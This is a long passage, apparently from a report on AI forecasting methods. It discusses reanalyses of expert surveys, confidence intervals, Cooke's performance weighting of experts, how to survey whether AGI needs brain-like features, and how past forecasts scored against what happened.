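This is a good reason not to extremize forecasts of AI catastrophe. Squaring the odds would turn the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction in the XPT into 0.1%. But many of those experts presumably regard 3% as alarmingly high compared with the risk from most technologies, so their shared evidence may point towards a higher risk. AI researchers also read much of the same research, so their evidence overlaps. And experts in most fields already give intervals that are too narrow.

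### Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with four changes, and rated how confident he was in each:

| Change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the spread of individual curves | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Merge HLMI and FAOL into one forecast | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
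| Take the median of the curves instead of the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Fit more flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

The flexible curves pass through all three of a respondent's points, which a gamma curve usually can't do. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but at least 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The squared-error method hardly penalises this, because it treats the difference between 90% and 99.98% like any other gap of ten percentage points. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones barely changed the combined forecast, so this flaw has little effect on ESPAI's headline dates.

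Adamczewski merged the two milestones by pooling the answers to both questions, giving HLMI and FAOL equal weight although more than twice as many people had answered about HLMI. He argues for merging partly on practical grounds, because six of the seven academic works he found that quoted either date gave only the one for HLMI. He also points out that ESPAI already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to pooling across wordings should object to that too.

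The table compares his result with the original method's. When he reran that method, he got a 50% date for FAOL of 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

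The merged forecast reaches 80% earlier than either original forecast. The main cause must be the switch from the mean to the median, because the flexible curves had little effect and the average of two curves always lies between them. This switch is the change Adamczewski is least confident in. He found that medians nearly always start below the mean and later overtake it, which makes the combined forecast look more certain. In his version, the chance of full automation rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years. With the original method, this takes 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL.

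The merged 50% date of 2073 is therefore hard to defend as a better estimate. It averages over an unexplained difference between two nearly identical questions, and its precision depends on a choice that could easily have gone the other way. Showing the spread is a much clearer improvement, because it makes a single year harder to treat as the view of the field. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

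### A narrow band around the average

The narrow band around the average curve in ESPAI's published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. It estimates how much the average would vary if AI Impacts surveyed another sample of the same size from the same kind of respondents. Readers could easily mistake its narrowness for agreement among experts.

Suppose half of 1,714 respondents say that HLMI is certain to exist by 2050 and half say that it is impossible. The mean is 50%, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the answers, is 50 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or 50/√1,714 ≈ 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the mean, from 47.6% to 52.4%. If four times as many people responded and split the same way, the interval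 would be half as wide, even though opinion would be just as divided.

Grace and colleagues make the same point about their own chart, where the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample grew. Adamczewski says an area containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. The confidence interval also excludes errors from non-response or wording.

### Weighting experts by their record

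All the rules so far treat experts equally, but Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

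The calibration score measures how well the results match those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in a bin and *p* the share that should have, the organiser calculates

2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*).

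The calibration score is then the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from a standard table for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score is higher for narrower intervals. For each seed question, the organiser takes a range wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer, plus a margin. If a bin has probability *p* and takes up a share *r* of this range, the score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

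In the following example, three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, their intervals are always in the middle of the range and the cut-off is 0.05. In practice, the organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
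| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Width of 90% interval, as a share of the range | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 | 2.38 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Weight | 68% | 32% | 0% |

For expert B, the sum over the bins is 0.311. Multiplying by 20 gives 6.2, and a perfectly calibrated expert would reach 6.2 or more about 10% of the time. Expert C's intervals are by far the most informative, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Even without a cut-off, C's weight would be only about 1%, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. If the three experts give an AI milestone chances of 20%, 40% and 90%, equal weights produce a forecast of 50%, while the weights calculated here produce 26%.

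Ten questions are very few for this purpose. If one of B's two answers in the lowest bin had fallen in the next bin up, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.10. B would then have had 59% of the weight and A 41%.

### Does weighting beat treating experts equally?

Early tests favoured Cooke's method, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two weaknesses in them. The tests judged the combined forecasts by the same product of scores that had set the weights, and they used the same seed questions for both. Cooke's method should be expected to win such tests, because its weights were set using the answers to those questions.

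Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, so that the weights weren't tested on the questions used to set them. Forecasts using these weights beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Their combined score, calibration multiplied by informativeness, was 44% higher on average. The gain came entirely from narrower distributions, which made the weighted forecasts about twice as informative, while their calibration score was only about three-quarters of that of the equally weighted ones. Someone who worries mainly about overconfidence, as users of AI forecasts probably should, might reasonably prefer equal weights.

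Other researchers have found weaker evidence for weighting. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, used the others to set the weights, and forecast the missing one. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage across 28 studies but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this kind of test is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so both experts get the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, so the removed tail gets 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

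The bias is real, but Colson and Cooke's test relies on Cooke's formula, and Cooke is not a neutral judge of it. Results on a different measure are therefore more persuasive. In a large analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, the truth was closer to the median of the weighted forecast in 74% of 75 million comparisons. All the comparisons came from 62 studies, however, so that number is less impressive than it sounds. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how far the forecasts' medians fell from the truth. The error was 58% smaller for performance-weighted distributions, and 29% smaller for equally weighted ones, than for an average of the experts' medians. So half of the improvement was available from combining whole distributions, without testing any experts.

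Weighting seems to help on average, though not reliably in any one study. In Colson and Cooke's data, it helped most when the best expert was well calibrated, and the average advantage shrank to 14% when even the best expert's calibration score was below 0.05.

### Are there seed questions for long-range AI forecasts?

Organisers can easily write seed questions about AI. They could ask experts for percentiles for a benchmark score at the end of the year, or for a result that a company has measured but not yet published. But experts who do well on these questions may not be better at forecasting 2050. Studies in other fields have a milder version of this problem, because their real targets also often remain unobserved. Colson and Cooke's tests therefore show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, and an organiser has to assume that it carries over to the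 target. That assumption is easier to accept when both questions are about the same volcano than when the seed question is about next year's coding benchmark and the target is the automation of all work.

Results on seed questions about AI would also tend to be correlated. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, scores on mathematics, coding and science tests may all exceed most experts' intervals at once, and one surprise will look like many separate errors. Calleo shows that Cooke's calibration score can then be badly misleading. In simulations with correlated seed questions, it rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three studies of social-science subjects, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this, because Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions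 has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. An organiser would do better to mix benchmarks with questions on chip production, regulation and company revenue.

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates of extinction risk but did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Weighting their forecasts by accuracy on those questions would therefore not help choose between the estimates.

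LEAP separates some of its forecasters by accuracy. Its organisers sorted public respondents this way, so they can check whether the more accurate ones expect something different from AI. Its superforecasters have also passed a kind of cut-off. Colson and Cooke note that the tournament that first identified superforecasters in effect gave 98% of its participants no weight. Neither method weights the AI experts individually, though their forecasts receive the most attention. LEAP could calculate such weights from the questions that resolve in its first year and test them on those that resolve in its second and third. That would show whether accuracy about AI lasts from one year to the next, but not whether it lasts for decades.

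## Asking whether general intelligence needs a brain-like design

Experts disagree about whether a machine has to resemble the brain to be generally intelligent. The answer affects what to fund, since someone who thinks the brain is the only workable model would put money into neuroscience, while someone who doesn't might buy more computing power. The question is also hard to survey experts on, because it has no date and nearly every word is ambiguous. Survey organisers have been interested in the subject since at least 1972, when Michie asked in a poll about "contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence", as Müller and Bostrom report.

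### Five meanings of "brain-like" and two of "needs"

Engineers could copy at least five things from the brain. The table compares each with the design of today's large language models, as far as developers have made it public.

| Feature | What copying it involves | Do today's language models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural wiring | Reproducing the connections of a real nervous system; at the extreme, whole brain emulation simulates an entire scanned brain | No |
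| Spiking units | Passing signals as brief pulses whose timing matters | No, their units pass ordinary numbers |
| Local learning rules | Adjusting each connection using only signals available at that connection | No, developers use backpropagation, which sends errors back through the whole network |
| Separate memory systems | Keeping a fast store for single events apart from a slow store for general knowledge | Partly, since many can save notes and look them up |
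| A body | Learning by acting in the physical world | Mostly no, they learn from text, images and tasks on computers |

All these models do borrow one idea from the brain, a network of simple units whose connections change with training. Even if two experts agree on every fact about AI, one who counts such a network as brain-like could say that the brain-like design has already won, while one who is thinking of spiking units could say that hardly anyone has tried it.

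Saying that general intelligence "needs" a feature can mean that no system without it could ever be generally intelligent, or, more weakly, that other approaches would work but take longer or cost more. A funder planning the next ten years cares mostly about the weaker meaning. Asking about five features in both senses makes ten separate questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

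AAAI (2025), the presidential panel's report, shows how easily these senses get mixed up. According to its chapter on embodied AI, the study of systems that act through a body, the field holds that the coupling of body and environment is "essential to achieving real intelligence in situated agents". On learning about cause and effect, however, the same chapter calls embodiment sufficient "but not strictly necessary". Someone asked whether intelligence needs a body could quote either statement, though both can be true, because a "situated agent" is by definition one that acts in a particular environment.

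The definition of general intelligence can also determine the answer. ESPAI's HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, so it needs some kind of body to do them, regardless of how it learned. LEAP's AGI only has to do non-physical work, which leaves open whether it needs a body.

### What surveys have asked so far

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI", using their own, easier definition of HLMI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are the shares for the options closest to the present question:

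| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science (the study of how minds work) | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine memory, reasoning and perception) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

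Ticking an approach means saying that it might help a lot, which is a much weaker claim than saying that HLMI needs it. Someone who ticked six boxes presumably didn't think all six were indispensable. The shares also can't be added up, because one person could tick several boxes. If "brain-like" covers computational neuroscience, neural networks and whole brain emulation, the share who ticked at least one of them could be anything from 42% to 100%.

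Some of the ticks are also hard to take literally. About 18% of respondents, some 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". If they meant it, they should have expected HLMI never to arrive, but only two people answered "never" when asked for the year by which it had a 10% chance. Müller and Bostrom cared little about the particular options. They put the question first partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving dates. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured an approach such as embodied systems expected HLMI later, and found no relevant correlation. The lack of correlation is a further reason to doubt that the ticks reflected beliefs about necessity, since people who think HLMI depends on a particularly difficult approach should expect it to take longer.

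The audience at the AI@50 conference in 2006 voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 who voted, 26 chose a hundred years or more and 19 chose never. The question was worded as if building a thinking machine required understanding the brain. Voters who thought engineers could build one without that understanding had no clear way to say so.

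The AAAI survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". That figure may not describe all 475 participants, because respondents chose which themes to answer. For example, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI.

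This question is about whether current methods are sufficient. Someone who thinks they aren't may believe AI needs a body, a new learning rule, or something nobody has thought of yet. Many respondents to the AAAI survey apparently thought it needs symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit statements by rules of logic and is not brain-like in any of the five senses. The survey asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques "required for reaching human-level reasoning", and 61.8% of those who answered put it at 50% or more. Of all the questions here, this one comes closest to asking whether a particular design is necessary, but the design is symbolic rather than brain-like. The percentage is also ambiguous, since half of a system's techniques could mean half of its code, its computing time or its ideas.

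News coverage blurred the result further. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented doubts that scaling up current approaches would be enough as a verdict that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. An approach that is not enough by itself may still be the right place to start. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes AAAI's question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. But AAAI's question was about scaling up current approaches, which would not include building a neural network with a new design and a new way of learning.

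In the spring of 2026, the eighth wave of LEAP asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions this question in its post on the wave but doesn't report the answers. Even if every panelist named the same enabling factor, that wouldn't show that AGI requires it, because an enabling factor only has to make AGI more likely by 2040. Cheap electricity, for example, could enable AGI without being necessary for intelligence. A blocking factor would be closer to a requirement if panelists said that AGI can't arrive until someone solves a particular problem, but the solution needn't come from the brain.

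The same post also defines AGI in two ways. The main text uses the definition with the 90th-percentile professional and the limit on cost. In a footnote, the system has to exceed "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost. AI could meet the two definitions years apart, and a feature that isn't needed to beat a good professional might be needed to beat the best one.

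### The likeliest design may not be a necessary one

Suppose two experts both think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and a 70% chance that it will be brain-like if it arrives by then. A survey with only these questions would show that they agree. They could still disagree about how likely AGI would be by 2040 if nobody could use methods derived from the brain.

| | First expert | Second expert |
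|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it is brain-like, if it arrives by then | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 without brain-derived methods | 15% | 45% |
| Share of the original chance that is lost | 70% | 10% |

Both experts give brain-like AGI by 2040 a chance of 0.50 × 0.70 = 35%, and AGI of some other design the remaining 15%. If brain-derived methods were unavailable, the first expert's forecast for AGI by 2040 would fall by the full 35 points, to 15%, because this expert thinks no other method would produce it in time. The second expert's forecast would fall by only 5 points, to 45%, because this expert thinks that in most cases where brain-like AGI comes first, other methods would also have succeeded by 2040. Asking experts which design will come first therefore doesn't reveal whether they think the others would also have arrived by then.

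In forecasting the winner, both experts give a 15% chance that AGI of another design will arrive by 2040. If it does, strict necessity is false, so neither expert can consistently think strict necessity is more than 85% likely. Their first two answers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 85%.

Even the first expert's 15% only covers the period up to 2040. Asking about a later date as well would distinguish the weaker sense of "needs" from something close to the strict one. Suppose this expert gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 if all methods are available. If the answer without brain-derived methods is 75%, the expert thinks other routes are slower. If it's still close to 15%, the expert thinks other routes probably won't work even with the extra time.

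The supposition has to remove the methods for a reason unrelated to how well they work, so that experts don't take their absence as a sign that they turned out to be useless. It also has to specify which methods it removes. A ban on all artificial neural networks would exclude most of modern AI and lower almost everyone's forecast, while a ban on only spiking units might not noticeably affect the leading companies' work.

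### Biases particular to this question

Specialists may favour their own field, either because they know its strengths best or because they have careers and funding at stake. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of people from the AGI conferences ticked whole brain emulation, compared with none of the most-cited AI authors. The AGI group supplied roughly two-thirds of the ticks for emulation, so the overall share of 29% depends heavily on how many people from those conferences replied. Only three of the 170 respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main discipline, compared with 107 in computer science, so changing all three's answers on an option would have moved its share by less than two percentage points.

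The AAAI survey had a similar problem because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 74% said the subject was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. AAAI warns readers about this self-selection. Those who agreed made up about 23% of everyone surveyed, and the views of those who skipped the topic are unknown.

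A fair sample would include enough neuroscientists, machine-learning researchers, roboticists and specialists in symbolic AI to report each group separately. Sarma and colleagues also want cognitive scientists and historians of technology involved in AI forecasting, which now draws on a narrow range of disciplines. Separate results are more useful than a pooled one, which depends on how many people from each field respond. If 60% of neuroscientists and 20% of machine-learning researchers thought AGI needed some feature of the brain, an equal mix would give 40%, while one neuroscientist for every nine machine-learning researchers would give 24%. Organisers can also ask neuroscientists which features are least likely to matter, and machine-learning researchers where their own methods are weakest, since these questions give people less reason to flatter their field.

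The phrase "current approaches" creates a different bias because its meaning changes over time. In early 2025 it meant large language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By late 2026 it also covers models that use tools, keep notes and work in large teams. If AAAI repeated its question word for word, more people might call success likely just because "current" now includes newer methods. A sceptic could also keep answering "unlikely" indefinitely, each time about more capable methods. Organisers can avoid both problems by naming a cut-off, such as methods that developers had described publicly by 1 January 2025, and by saying whether "scaling up" includes new training methods or only more data and computing power.

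The word "brain-like" may also sway respondents, because it could make a design sound advanced to some and naive to others. Organisers can test this by showing half the sample the word and the other half only a description of the feature, such as units that communicate by timed pulses.

### A model set of questions

An organiser could start with a checklist that lets outsiders classify any AI system. These rules are a first draft:

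| Feature | Judges answer yes if |
|---|---|
| Neural wiring | Developers took most of the main network's connections from measurements of an animal or human nervous system |
| Spiking units | Most of the units pass signals as timed pulses |
| Local learning rules | The system gained most of its ability through rules that use only signals at each connection, plus at most a general reward signal |
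| Separate memory systems | The system stores single events quickly in one place, and a regular process moves what is useful into a slower, general store |
| A body | The system learned a substantial part of its non-physical skills by controlling a physical body |

A feature should count only if the system relies on it. Otherwise, an AGI that happened to control a robot arm would count as embodied. Where possible, judges should see how well the system does with the feature switched off. They should also try the checklist on a dozen existing systems before the survey starts. If they can't agree on those, the rules need more work, probably including a clearer account of what counts as "substantial".

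The main questions then use one definition of AGI, here LEAP's, and one feature at a time:

1. What is the probability that AGI exists by the end of 2040, 2060 and 2100?
2. If AGI exists by the end of 2040, what is the probability that the first such system has this feature?
3. Suppose that from 1 January 2028 nobody can use this feature, for reasons unrelated to how well it works, and that every other method remains available. What is the probability that AGI exists by the end of 2040, 2060 and 2100?
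4. What is the probability that no system without this feature could ever be AGI, however much time and computing power its developers had?

Answering about all five features would be tiring, so each person could answer about two, chosen at random. A panel the size of LEAP's would then supply about 136 answers per feature. The survey software can apply the coherence test as people answer. In the two-expert example, an answer below 15% to the third question would be suspicious, because AGI of another design already has a 15% chance when every method is available. The respondent may have a good explanation, such as that other designs depend on ideas from brain-derived systems, but should have to give it.

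Only the first two questions can resolve in the ordinary way. The third describes a world that won't exist. The fourth can resolve in just one direction, since a single AGI without the feature would prove that the feature is unnecessary, while a brain-like AGI would prove only that a brain-like design is sufficient. Organisers can publish the answers to both without scoring them, and add milestones that resolve within a few years:

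- By the end of 2029, will a network made mainly of spiking units come within five percentage points of the best conventional model on a named reasoning test?
- By the end of 2029, will any of the five highest-scoring models have learned mainly through local rules?
- By the end of 2029, will a model that has never controlled a body guide people through unfamiliar household repairs as well as an experienced tradesperson does?

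Respondents would give a probability for each milestone and say how they would answer the third question if that milestone were reached. These tests should not rely on an existing benchmark without a plan to refresh it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and favour tests with new or privately held questions.

In a Delphi round, panelists would then see each other's arguments before any numbers, without learning which field each argument came from. The facilitator would ask each contributor which sense of "needs" their argument supports. "The brain is the only proven example of general intelligence" shows that a brain-like design can work, but not that other designs can't. "The brain learns from far less data" suggests that other designs may be less efficient. "Language models don't keep learning after training" identifies an ability that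 AGI may need, but engineers might provide it by a method that no brain uses. Many panelists would probably find that their best argument supports a weaker claim than they had been making.

Agreement on terms wouldn't end every dispute. Sarma and colleagues list the limits of current approaches among the main cruxes about AGI, and observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The round would at least show which disagreements remain when everyone answers the same question.

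The last requirement is a panel of judges, appointed before the survey, who decide whether a system is AGI and which of the survey's boxes apply to it. Company leaders would be a poor choice. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that profit from the claim.

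If five judges each classify a system correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right 94% of the time. Judges from one discipline would tend to make the same mistakes, so the panel should mix fields, as the survey does. The judges would also need confidential access to companies' secret designs. If a developer refused access, the judges should be able to answer "can't tell" instead of guessing, and the organiser should cancel the affected forecasts.

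### What progress up to late 2026 settles

The AAAI survey predates the systems of 2026. Its researchers saw fundamental shortcomings in the designs of the time, The Decoder reported, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning, and no structured, human-like memory for events. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% with the standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments, infer the goal and plan its actions without instructions. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, according to the AGI Society.

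The gap between those scores suggests that some kind of memory matters a great deal. But letting a model keep its earlier reasoning is an engineering fix that doesn't require copying the brain. A system with this fix would probably fail the checklist, which requires a process that moves useful memories into a slower store. A looser rule that counted any separate memory would classify the same system as brain-like, so a forecast about "brain-like AGI" could resolve either way depending on which rule was used.

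In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result arrived in September 2026. One success is enough to refute the claim that a brain-like design is strictly necessary, so research mathematics at the highest level doesn't require wiring copied from the brain, spiking units or a body, unless OpenAI's models have one of these features and nobody outside the company knows about it.

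Whether AGI requires any brain-like features depends partly on whether AGI already exists. If Huang and Brockman are right that it does, every feature that GPT-6 Astra lacks is unnecessary, and most of this question is settled. LEAP's definition would first require evidence that a system beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a mathematics proof and a high score on one test don't show that. A defender of brain-like design can still argue that the missing abilities, such as learning on the job for months, are the ones that need it, though fewer abilities are missing than in 2025.

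This progress also doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, because they said "unlikely" rather than "impossible", and the systems of 2026 may owe as much to new methods as to scale. It can't show whether a brain-like design would have been quicker either, because nobody has spent a similar amount on one.

The weaker sense of "needs" may soon matter less. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, with AI speeding up research in a way that might reinforce itself. If AI systems do most of the research, a route that would have taken people twenty extra years might take one extra year, and a design that was too laborious to copy from the brain might become practical. Two experts could then give different answers to the third question only because they expect different amounts of help from AI. Organisers should also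 ask how much help experts expect, and compare answers among those who expect similar amounts.

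## How the forecasts compare with what happened

In the AI forecasts that can now be checked, researchers, superforecasters and the public mostly expected slower progress than occurred on benchmarks, in mathematics and in company revenue. But several forecasts about games, robots and public attitudes predicted faster change than occurred, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy so far.

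### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that before the US Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa, while the price on the prediction market Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and the market 0.32. If he had lost, the superforecasters would have scored 0.27 and the market 0.18.

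Under this rule, people do best by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says 70% has an expected score of 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21. Saying 90% would worsen the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.30.

When organisers score numerical forecasts, they have to check how wide the intervals are as well as how many contain the true value. Otherwise, a forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one that is far too narrow.

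A forecast for a given date is harder to score before that date. If a researcher said in 2016 that AI would probably reach some milestone by 2026, its absence in 2023 didn't show whether the forecast was right. Levermore (2023) instead estimated the chance that respondents to the 2016 ESPAI had given each of 32 tasks of being achieved within the time already passed, taken as 5.5 years. For writing simple Python programs, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore rounded down to the last stated probability, 10%. AI could write such programs by then, so the forecast scored 0.81, where lower is better. A straight line between the two points would give a 24% chance and a score of 0.57. Rounding down makes the experts look worse on tasks that AI achieved and slightly better on the rest.

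Early arrivals can also be counted as soon as they happen, but late ones can't be counted until the forecast date has passed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance within ten. After three years, about two will have happened. Measured against the ten-year date, those two are early and none can yet be late, so the panel looks too cautious. A fair comparison sets the number that happened against the number the forecasts implied by then, which is also two.

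### ESPAI's milestones

The 2016 survey did well on that comparison. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and the forecasts implied about 9. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

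However, someone who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right share. The judging was uncertain, and Levermore thought the true number of achieved tasks could be from 7 to 15.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts six of the same milestones that came earlier than the 2016 median and six that came later. Some of the late ones were tasks that respondents had thought easy. They gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players by 2020, and a 90% chance by 2022. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021 and to handle telephone banking by 2022. None of this had happened by 2023. But AI could answer open-ended factual questions four years earlier than forecast and write simple Python five years earlier. Levermore also noticed that progress was faster than expected in text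 and code and slower in games and robotics.

The 2022 forecasts look far worse. Alexander, writing in 2023, lists nine milestones that AI reached before the new median date and none that it reached late, but none could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024. AI had also reached three of the nine before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet respondents put that milestone in 2027. Some may have assumed that no survey would ask about milestones that had already been reached.

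The forecasts for the other six milestones are harder to excuse. At least five of the six arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of happening, and a calibrated panel should expect only about three of all its milestones ever to arrive that early. Five of the six came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey, when their median forecast dates were still four to ten years away. The experts also predicted the order poorly this time, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

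Alexander suspects that the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. The median milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so the habit of always putting AI the same number of years away may have affected these forecasts too. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task would have done well in 2016 and badly in 2022.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 round expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in leading journals and 27 years to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The next year's survey put the harder milestone at about 2054, four years later than the 2023 round had. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after that survey. A result that important would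 also be publishable in a leading journal, a milestone respondents had forecast for 2066 in the 2016 round and 2037 in the 2022 round.

Other forecasters did only somewhat better. Todd gave a Millennium-type result a 7% chance by December 2027 and recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040. Now that the event has happened, the 2030 forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and the 2040 forecast 0.16, where lower is better. Both describe the same set of expectations, so how accurate forecasters look can depend on which horizon the organiser chose.

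### The XPT's first results

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. (The total is larger than the tournament's 59 questions presumably because many of them covered several dates.) The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
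| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups thought these outcomes were unlikely, especially the superforecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, got similar results from earlier forecasting contests on benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, both kinds of forecaster underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

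Across all 38 XPT questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Climate technology helps explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate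 technology, so their better AI forecasts may reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it.

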